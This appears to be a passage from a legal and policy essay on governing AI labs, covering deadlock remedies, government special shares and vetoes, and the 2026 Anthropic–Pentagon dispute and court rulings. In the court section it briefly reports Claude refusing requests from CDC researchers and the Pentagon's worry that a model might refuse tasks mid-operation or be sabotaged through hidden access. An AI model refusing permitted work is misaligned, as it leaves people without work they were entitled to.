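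The founders blocked each other's decisions on acquisitions, hiring, pay and offices, which the Court of Chancery called "mutual hostaging". Acquisitions had usually accounted for 16.5% to 20% of annual revenue, but the company had made none since 2013. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Shawe v. Elting* (2017), senior staff called the feud the company's biggest problem.

Elting asked the court for a custodian in May 2014. That December it refused to appoint even a temporary one, as Delaware Litigation's *Chancery Refuses to Appoint Temporary Custodian for Deadlocked Company* (2014) reports. Later it appointed a custodian to act as a mediator, but the mediation failed. After a six-day trial, the court considered three options:

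- It could leave the founders to sort things out. The court rejected this because their feud was already harming the business.
- It could appoint a custodian to break ties, perhaps as a third director. The founders were fairly young, so the court might have had to supervise the company for decades.
- It could have a custodian sell the company. The court thought this should be a last resort, but ordered it in August 2015.

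In July 2016 the court issued an order setting out how to carry out the sale, according to LexBlog's *Chancery Denies Application for Interlocutory Appeal in TransPerfect Global, Inc. Case* (2017). The Supreme Court upheld the decision in 2017 and rejected the final challenge to the sale on 3 May 2018, according to Fox Rothschild's *Chancery Approves Sale of TransPerfect Global, Inc*. The process had taken almost four years. Shawe, whose misconduct the court had described at length, bought Elting's half.

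*Shawe v. Elting* (2018), a law review article named after the case, argues that the courts were too quick to find irreparable harm and intervene. If later judges agree, a lab that is still making money might have to wait even longer for a court to act.

Section 226 would probably not cover a clash between a state and a mission body. If Anthropic's board voted for a sale and the state refused its consent, the directors would not be divided, and the stockholders could still elect their successors. The section might apply if a government director caused the board to split four to four, but whoever petitioned the court would have to show a threat of irreparable injury. At OpenAI the Foundation could end such a split by replacing directors, so a court would have no reason to step in.

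A deadlock within the Foundation's own board could also reach the court. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 226* shows that anyone who seeks a custodian for a charitable corporation without stock must send Delaware's attorney general a copy of the application within a week. That would bring in an official who already has the power to enforce the Foundation's purpose.

Selling the company also makes less sense for a lab than it did for TransPerfect. Elting and Shawe mainly needed to separate, and money could compensate whoever left. But choosing a lab's new owner is one of the decisions that the state and the mission body most want to control. A drafter should therefore write a way out of deadlock into the certificate instead of relying on a judge to find one.

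### Ways out that a drafter can write in advance

The certificate could treat silence as consent after a deadline of, for example, 20 days. California's 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation approves a sale works in a similar way. A deadline suits an emergency share issue, where the most likely problem is an official who never replies. But it doesn't resolve a disagreement, since a holder that wants to refuse can do so before the deadline. It would also be reckless to treat silence as permission to release a dangerous model.

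A temporary veto suits releases better. The state might be able to delay a model for 60 days, and for another 60 if it gave new reasons. During that time the lab could improve its safeguards, and banks could fix flaws the model had found in their software. But the release can go ahead afterwards even if the danger remains, so a temporary veto is useful only against harms that time reduces. For a sale, a temporary veto can be as powerful as a permanent one. Pennsylvania's attorney general needed only 36 days to stop the sale of Hershey.

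An outside arbiter can decide when the veto holders cannot agree. Arbiters are often tempted to split the difference, which rewards exaggeration. On the scale used above, the midpoint between 0.2 and the state's ideal of 0.8 is 0.5. If the state pretended that its ideal was 1, the midpoint would rise to 0.6. American baseball avoids this problem in salary disputes by making arbitrators pick either the player's figure or the team's, so an extreme demand will probably lose.

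It would be hard to find an arbiter who understood AI, could see classified evidence, and depended on neither the government nor the industry. Such a person could reasonably decide a factual question, such as whether a model exceeds a published threshold, but it would be much harder to have an outsider settle a dispute about what the mission means.

A casting vote is a quick and inexpensive way to break a tie on a board, but it has no effect on a veto that belongs to a share. Volkswagen's chair has a casting vote, and Anthropic's certificate gave one to its chief executive before the listing. A casting vote also removes its holder's reason to compromise. If the government's director had the casting vote on an evenly split board, the government's side would win every tie.

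Giving the state and the mission body separate domains avoids many conflicts, because only one of them decides each matter. The state could control transfers of model weights abroad and sales to foreign buyers, while the mission body kept safety decisions and the choice of directors. This seems the best starting point for a lab, but some acts fall in both domains. For example, posting a model's weights online is a safety decision that also sends the weights abroad.

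Companies may also restructure a decision so that it falls in the easier domain. Tsebelis describes how, when French President Mitterrand refused to sign the government's ordinances, the majority in parliament introduced the same measures as ordinary laws, which he could not veto. Similarly, if only a sale needed consent, a lab could license its best model to a foreign company instead of selling it.

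A related option is to require consent from either holder instead of both. loops notes that earlier versions of Anthropic's certificate did this for certain matters, which needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the director elected by investors. Deadlock becomes much less likely, but protection is also much weaker, because managers need to persuade only the more agreeable side. This could work for routine share issues, but not for releasing a dangerous model.

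The last remedy is a buyout, in which one side pays the other to leave. The company could buy back the state's share for a dollar, but if it could do this at any time, it would remove the veto whenever the state tried to use it. The mission body's share is even harder to buy, because money would not compensate the public for losing the mission.

A narrower version might work for sales. If the state blocked a $150 million sale of a laboratory, it would have 90 days to buy the laboratory at the same price or let the sale proceed. Officials would then have to decide whether the security risk justified spending $150 million of public money. But a government purchase would take the laboratory out of the mission body's control, so the mission body should have to approve it.

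Each of these remedies can be abused, by the company as well as by the two holders.

| Remedy | How someone could abuse it | What would show this |
|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as consent | Managers send dozens of requests before a holiday, or a holder keeps calling requests incomplete so that the deadline never starts | Requests bunched around certain dates; repeated demands for minor documents |
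| Temporary veto | A holder renews it for reasons it already knew, or managers wait for it to expire without fixing anything | Renewals that repeat earlier reasons; no change to the model or its safeguards |
| Outside arbiter | One side influences who gets the job or where the arbiter works next | Unexplained rulings that nearly always favour the same side; later jobs with that side |
| Casting vote | Someone keeps a seat empty to create ties | A long vacancy, with several close votes while it lasts |
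| Separate domains | A holder stretches its domain, or managers restructure a deal to avoid one | The same kind of act under a new label; licences that transfer almost everything a sale would |
| Buyout | The company finds a friendly bidder to name an inflated price, or the state blocks a sale to get the asset for itself | A bidder without financing or with ties to the company; a government plan to buy that predates the refusal |

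Outsiders could spot most of these signs only if the company kept proper records. The certificate should require it to log every request for consent, with the date, the answer and the reasons. The log should also include requests that managers withdrew after an informal warning like the one U.S. Steel received over Granite City. The company could publish the number of requests, refusals and extensions each year and keep the classified details secret.

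## Whose purpose prevails

A deadlock clause can end a dispute between a government and a mission body without anyone deciding whose aims matter more. Anthropic and the Pentagon fought publicly over that question in 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a person deciding. The government held no share in Anthropic, so the dispute is a good test of what a share would have added.

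### The purposes side by side

| Holder | Purpose | Who can go to court over it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |
| Anthropic and its trust | Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | Stockholders with enough shares; for the trust agreement, Anthropic and some stockholders |
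| Stockholders of either company | A return on their investment | Stockholders |
| Federal government | The security and welfare of the United States | People and companies whose legal rights it violates |

Anthropic describes the trust's task as helping to ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. This is a weaker task than putting humanity first, and weaker than the table might suggest.

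These purposes usually support the same decision. Nobody listed in the table wants a model that helps terrorists build a biological weapon. The purposes conflict when a decision helps Americans but harms others, since Americans are only about 4% of humanity.

Suppose a lab could earn $500 million a year by selling the Pentagon a system that picks targets faster than any rival's. Stockholders would gain revenue, and the government would gain a military advantage. Humanity might gain if the system deterred a war, or lose if it started an arms race. A mission body would have to guess which was more likely, and two sincere trustees could easily disagree.

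### What the law ranks and what it leaves open

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law requires PBC directors to balance profit, the interests of the people affected and the public benefit, but it does not rank them. Directors satisfy this duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid a decision that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve. A board would probably have met this test whether it accepted or refused the Pentagon's terms.

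Directors can also consider national security even if the government holds no share, because the people whom the company affects include soldiers and civilians whom its models might protect. But the section gives none of those people a right to sue Anthropic's directors, whether they are Americans who fear surveillance or soldiers who want better weapons.

Under section 367, shareholders can sue over the balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's listing price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough. OpenAI is unlisted, so a plaintiff would need roughly $25 billion of stock at its November valuation.

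Under this rule, Anthropic's trust apparently cannot sue over the balance, because it owns only one share out of about 13 billion. A government with a single special share could not sue either, unless it also bought $2 million of ordinary stock. Even then, it would probably lose, because the test is so lenient.

OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security issues. Anthropic does not seem to have announced a similar rule.

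The people who run the mission bodies have narrower duties than company directors. A director of the OpenAI Foundation must advance its charitable purpose, so they may support a military contract because they believe American strength benefits humanity, but not just to put the United States ahead of everyone else. A court would struggle to tell these motives apart, because both lead to the same vote. Anthropic's trustees must likewise serve their trust's purpose, but the directors they elect owe their duties to the company.

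A government that holds a veto owes the company almost nothing under corporate law. Under the Basho decision, a stockholder may use a veto selfishly unless it also controls the company or the deal. Public law imposes more limits. The First Amendment forbids officials from punishing a company for what it says, and the Fifth requires a fair process before they take away certain rights. The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers, but the Act does not cover the president's own decisions. It is also unsettled whether an agency that refuses consent as a stockholder has taken the kind of action a court can review.

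### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic later supplied Claude Gov, a version with looser rules than those for ordinary customers. The military could use it for offensive cyber operations and to analyse foreign intelligence, but the rules always prohibited the two uses that later caused the dispute.

The limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude, and could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. Judge Rita Lin described these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement at the time. It gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth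 up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, given how serious a mistake could be. He objected to mass surveillance partly because legislators had written the law before AI changed what a government could learn about its citizens. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

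Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both essential and a danger to national security.

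Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

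The formal letter arrived on 4 March. That morning Emil Michael, the official who had written the Pentagon's risk assessment, emailed Amodei about a new contract and said, "I think we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic had to sue twice because the Pentagon had used two statutes, section 3252 of the federal code on the armed forces and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Challenges to a FASCSA designation go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

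| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, by one judge | 25 September 2026, by two judges to one |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government unlawfully punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Effect | Strikes down that designation and the wider bans | The Pentagon can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

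In March Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes her as writing that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command. Her August ruling made the block permanent. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had no good evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own models.

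The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might have hidden access to Claude during military operations. The government's lawyers later backed away from this claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin dismissed Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

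The D.C. Circuit had been more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority upheld the designation. It accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task during an operation.

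The two courts also seem to have read some of the same events differently. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists two pieces of evidence that persuaded the majority: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Lin appears to have considered both incidents. In her account, the researchers worked for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and were using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation.

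The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, because the statutes differ. This difference explains why the courts disagreed about motive, but it explains less well why only one of them found unlawful retaliation, when the same officials had acted against the same company in the same week.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the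 case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. When the National Law Review published *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, there had been no further action in the California case since the permanent injunction.

The Pentagon has stopped using Anthropic's products, a spokesperson says in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. Neither court ordered Anthropic to drop its limits. For now, a lab can keep a mission that leads it to refuse some military uses, but it may lose all its work for the Pentagon.

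### What a special share would have changed

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to provide a service on the Pentagon's terms, and a veto cannot compel a company to do that. Even if the government had been able to block a sale of Anthropic or a transfer of its models abroad, it could not have used either power to put an unrestricted Claude on a military network.

Even a veto over Anthropic's rules for customers would not have helped Hegseth. The military's contract terms had included the two limits from the beginning, so refusing consent to a change would have kept them in place. The government could only have stopped Anthropic from adding a third. A clause like U.S. Steel's on trade actions would have helped him far more, because the government can tell a company what to supply if the company must follow its recommendations.

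A single board seat would probably have made little difference either. Amodei led the refusal himself, and one government director could not have outvoted the rest of the board. A Pentagon official in that seat would have been on both sides of the negotiation and should have left the room when the board discussed it. But if the other directors had split evenly over the demand, the government's vote could have broken the tie.

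A government veto would have made the most difference by letting officials use an unrelated decision as leverage. Later in 2026 Anthropic rewrote its certificate and raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market listing, about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon agreement. If the new certificate had required the government's consent, officials could have withheld it until Anthropic dropped the two limits, without mentioning weapons in public. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million customer, but giving up the listing would have been much harder.

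Anthropic would also have had a weaker case in court. Lin relied heavily on posts by Trump and Hegseth and on a memorandum that tied the company's rising "risk level" partly to its dealings with the press. An official who refused consent without giving a reason would have left far less evidence of retaliation. The First Amendment would still have applied, but the company would have struggled to prove a violation.

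Anthropic's purpose prevailed inside the company because its managers wanted it to. The trust had no known power to veto a military contract. If Amodei and the board had wanted to accept the Pentagon's terms, the trustees could only have replaced some of the directors, probably too late to stop the deal.

### Should elected officials have the last word?

Trump and Hegseth both argued that elected leaders, not technology executives, should decide how the military fights. Their argument has considerable merit, because voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's trustees, who choose their own successors. If every supplier ruled out operations it disliked, companies would be making a large part of defence policy.

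The government's best evidence is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin treated this as an offer of flexibility rather than a demand for a place in the chain of command. Even so, a commander under missile attack should not have to call a software company for an exception, whatever the company's intentions.

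But Anthropic never tried to stop the military from buying from somebody else. Refusing to sell a service is a much smaller power than controlling an army, and most companies have it. The argument from elections also supports a veto that Congress has defined in a statute more strongly than it supports one cabinet secretary's threat with a three-day deadline.

People outside the United States would bear many of the risks of autonomous weapons, but they cannot vote for the president or the trustees. The trustees are at least supposed to care about them.

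### Should mission bodies check the government?

The opposite view is that a lab should be able to refuse the state, especially where the law is out of date. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed the August ruling as a defence of Anthropic's right to speak against surveillance (*Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former national security officials were among those who asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the filings included a claim that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

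A private lab's refusal is a strong check only if the government cannot easily turn to another supplier. Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". OpenAI and Anthropic have very similar missions but answered the same request differently in the same week, so a mission to benefit humanity is evidently too vague to predict what a lab will refuse.

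That is an argument against giving mission bodies the last word on everything, but it doesn't justify letting the government override them, because a refusal by one lab still gives the public, Congress and other labs a reason to look at what the military is asking for. Few people would have heard about the demand for "all lawful uses" if Anthropic had quietly agreed to it.

### What if both are captured?

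A government can fall under the influence of the companies it supervises, or use its power to reward friends. A nonprofit or trust can become too close to managers or investors. Combining government and nonprofit or trust control protects against some of these risks but makes other problems worse.

Suppose each veto holder has a 10% chance of being captured, meaning that it serves somebody's private interests rather than its purpose. If the risks are independent, there is a 1% chance that both are captured and consent to a harmful sale, and a 19% chance that at least one is captured and can block a good decision. Two vetoes are therefore much better at preventing harmful acts than at allowing useful ones.

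The risks are unlikely to be independent, so the 1% could easily be 5%. An administration that wanted to help a favoured investor might also pressure the trustees, and managers of a lab that depends on federal contracts have a reason to want cooperative trustees.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries that a state that is owner, customer and regulator at once would go easy on the company or use it for political ends. To reduce this danger, he proposes that a separate public fund hold the state's shares, with limited votes or none, and that the government get no special power over the models' output. Independent regulators and courts would enforce general laws on safety and content.

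Like other profit-sharing plans, his design would not let the government block the sale of a lab. But his separation of roles would also suit a special share. The Pentagon is a customer, so it should not also decide whether the company may raise money.

### Replacing private missions with public ownership

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, would remove the conflict by ending the labs' private missions. They argue that both labs promised to serve humanity at first but became ordinary companies that protect their investors' money. If the labs fail financially, Schneier and Sanders want Congress to turn their research into something like national laboratories and run their data centres like public utilities. Staff would earn civil service pay. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already have public AI labs.

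Their title sets a condition, that the markets reject the labs, which has not been met. When they wrote in August, AI stocks were falling and they doubted that the labs would ever make a sustainable profit. Since then, Anthropic has completed its record listing and OpenAI has raised money at a higher valuation. The markets could still turn against either company.

Public ownership would also have settled the 2026 dispute in the Pentagon's favour unless Congress had intervened. If Claude had belonged to a federal agency in February, the agency's director would have worked for the president who wanted the limits gone. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent this, and a statute could protect a public lab as some laws protect independent agencies. But the lab would then need a purpose that officials could not easily override and people who were hard to remove, which would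 amount to something like a mission body.

### Stagnation and favouritism

The free-market think tank R Street objects to government stakes of any size. It argues that once a government owns a share in a company, officials start making the company's business decisions, and it gives three European examples.

Germany kept a large stake in Deutsche Telekom after privatizing it. According to R Street, the company used its political protection to defend an old copper network while Scandinavia moved ahead on broadband. When production problems delayed the Airbus A380 by more than two years, French and German leaders negotiated over whose workers would lose their jobs. In 2015, the French government spent about $1.3 billion to raise its stake in Renault from 15% to almost 20% so it could defeat the board's proposal to keep one vote per share.

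These are ordinary stakes, with dividends and votes, although R Street calls them golden shares. The evidence is also weaker than R Street's confident conclusion suggests. A fully private company with a copper network would also have wanted to protect it, and R Street acknowledges that Airbus became a successful rival to Boeing despite the political interference.

Renault is the most relevant case, but it is awkward for anyone who prefers a special share. France had to spend public money, in the open, to get its way, whereas a special share with a veto over changes to voting rights could have achieved the same result for one euro.

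R Street's argument about speech does not depend on the European cases. A lab's products are largely text, assessments and advice that people use to form opinions. An administration with leverage over a lab could press for changes to how its models discuss elections or the president, and outsiders might never notice. This risk seems a good reason to exclude anything to do with a model's content from the state's veto, though it does little to justify opposing a veto over the sale of the company to a foreign government.

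### Writing an answer into the share

The case for state priority is strongest where a decision could put a dangerous capability in foreign hands, and weakest where the state wants to change what a lab makes or says. A drafter can reflect this difference by using the separate domains already suggested for avoiding deadlock. The government would control sales to foreign buyers and transfers of model weights abroad. The nonprofit or trust's domain should cover safeguards, what the models may say, and the uses the company refuses to support for any customer, including the government.

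Under this rule, the Pentagon could have ended its dealings with Anthropic in 2026 but could not have used a special share to make them continue. Classified reasons do little damage if the certificate defines each subject by the act it covers. The government could then object to a copy of the weights in Frankfurt without explaining why. A subject such as "matters affecting intelligence operations" would bring back the problem of secret definitions.

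A mission clause would limit how the state may use the vetoes it has. It might look like this:

*The holder may refuse consent only to prevent a specific threat to national security, and may not use a refusal to obtain a change in the company's public benefit, safeguards or terms of supply.*

The second half would prohibit the bargain over Anthropic's listing described above. A more ambitious clause could require the government to use its veto for the benefit of humanity, but officials answer to American voters, and it is hard to imagine a judge ordering them to give foreigners' interests equal weight. Secrecy weakens even the modest version, because the company would have to prove that officials had an improper aim, which a classified explanation could hide. The certificate should therefore make a refusal lapse after a short period unless officials show a judge the specific threat.

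Publishing reasons would help correct mistakes as well as expose bad motives. The Pentagon's assessment rested on what Lin called a "core misunderstanding" of how Claude works, which Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" if asked (quoted in Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*). If the four pages had stayed secret, the claim about hidden access might have gone uncorrected.

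The government will have to keep some of its reasons for a veto secret, such as those that would reveal a spy. It could then publish a summary of which act it is blocking and what kind of harm it fears. A summary that cites only "national security" should not be enough. The government could give the full reasons to the intelligence committees in Congress and to someone at the company who has a security clearance.

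Judicial review needs a statutory basis. In the California case, several agencies argued that they were only doing "internal IT housekeeping" when they dropped Claude, so there was no official action to review. Lin rejected this argument for eight of them. An agency with a special share could argue that it had only used a stockholder's right, and that argument might be more likely to succeed. Congress could rule it out by making every refusal reviewable. Congress should also give the decision to an official other than the president, because the APA does not cover the president's actions.

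Classified evidence is a bigger problem for judicial review than for any of the other answers. A judge can read it in private, but the company cannot rebut evidence it has not seen, and judges tend to defer to the government on security even when both sides see all the evidence. The appeals court in *Ralls* set a useful minimum by requiring the government to disclose its unclassified evidence and let the company respond. On those terms, courts would probably catch carelessness and open retaliation, but they would rarely correct an official who followed the procedure and misjudged the risk.

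Finally, to protect trustees and Foundation directors who might say no, the certificate could bar the government from any role in choosing or removing them, and from making its consent depend on who they are. Anthropic's trustees would also be safer with staggered terms of perhaps five years. With one-year terms, an administration could remove a trustee just by persuading the others not to reappoint that person.

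A mission body needs at least one member with a security clearance who can read secret evidence. Otherwise, it has to rely on the government's account of that evidence. But the government grants and withdraws clearances, and courts seldom review those decisions. If trustees needed a clearance to serve, officials could force one out by withdrawing it for secret reasons, even if a rule limited their power to remove trustees. The trust agreement should let trustees keep their seats and votes if they lose a clearance, and let the trust nominate someone else to read the classified material.
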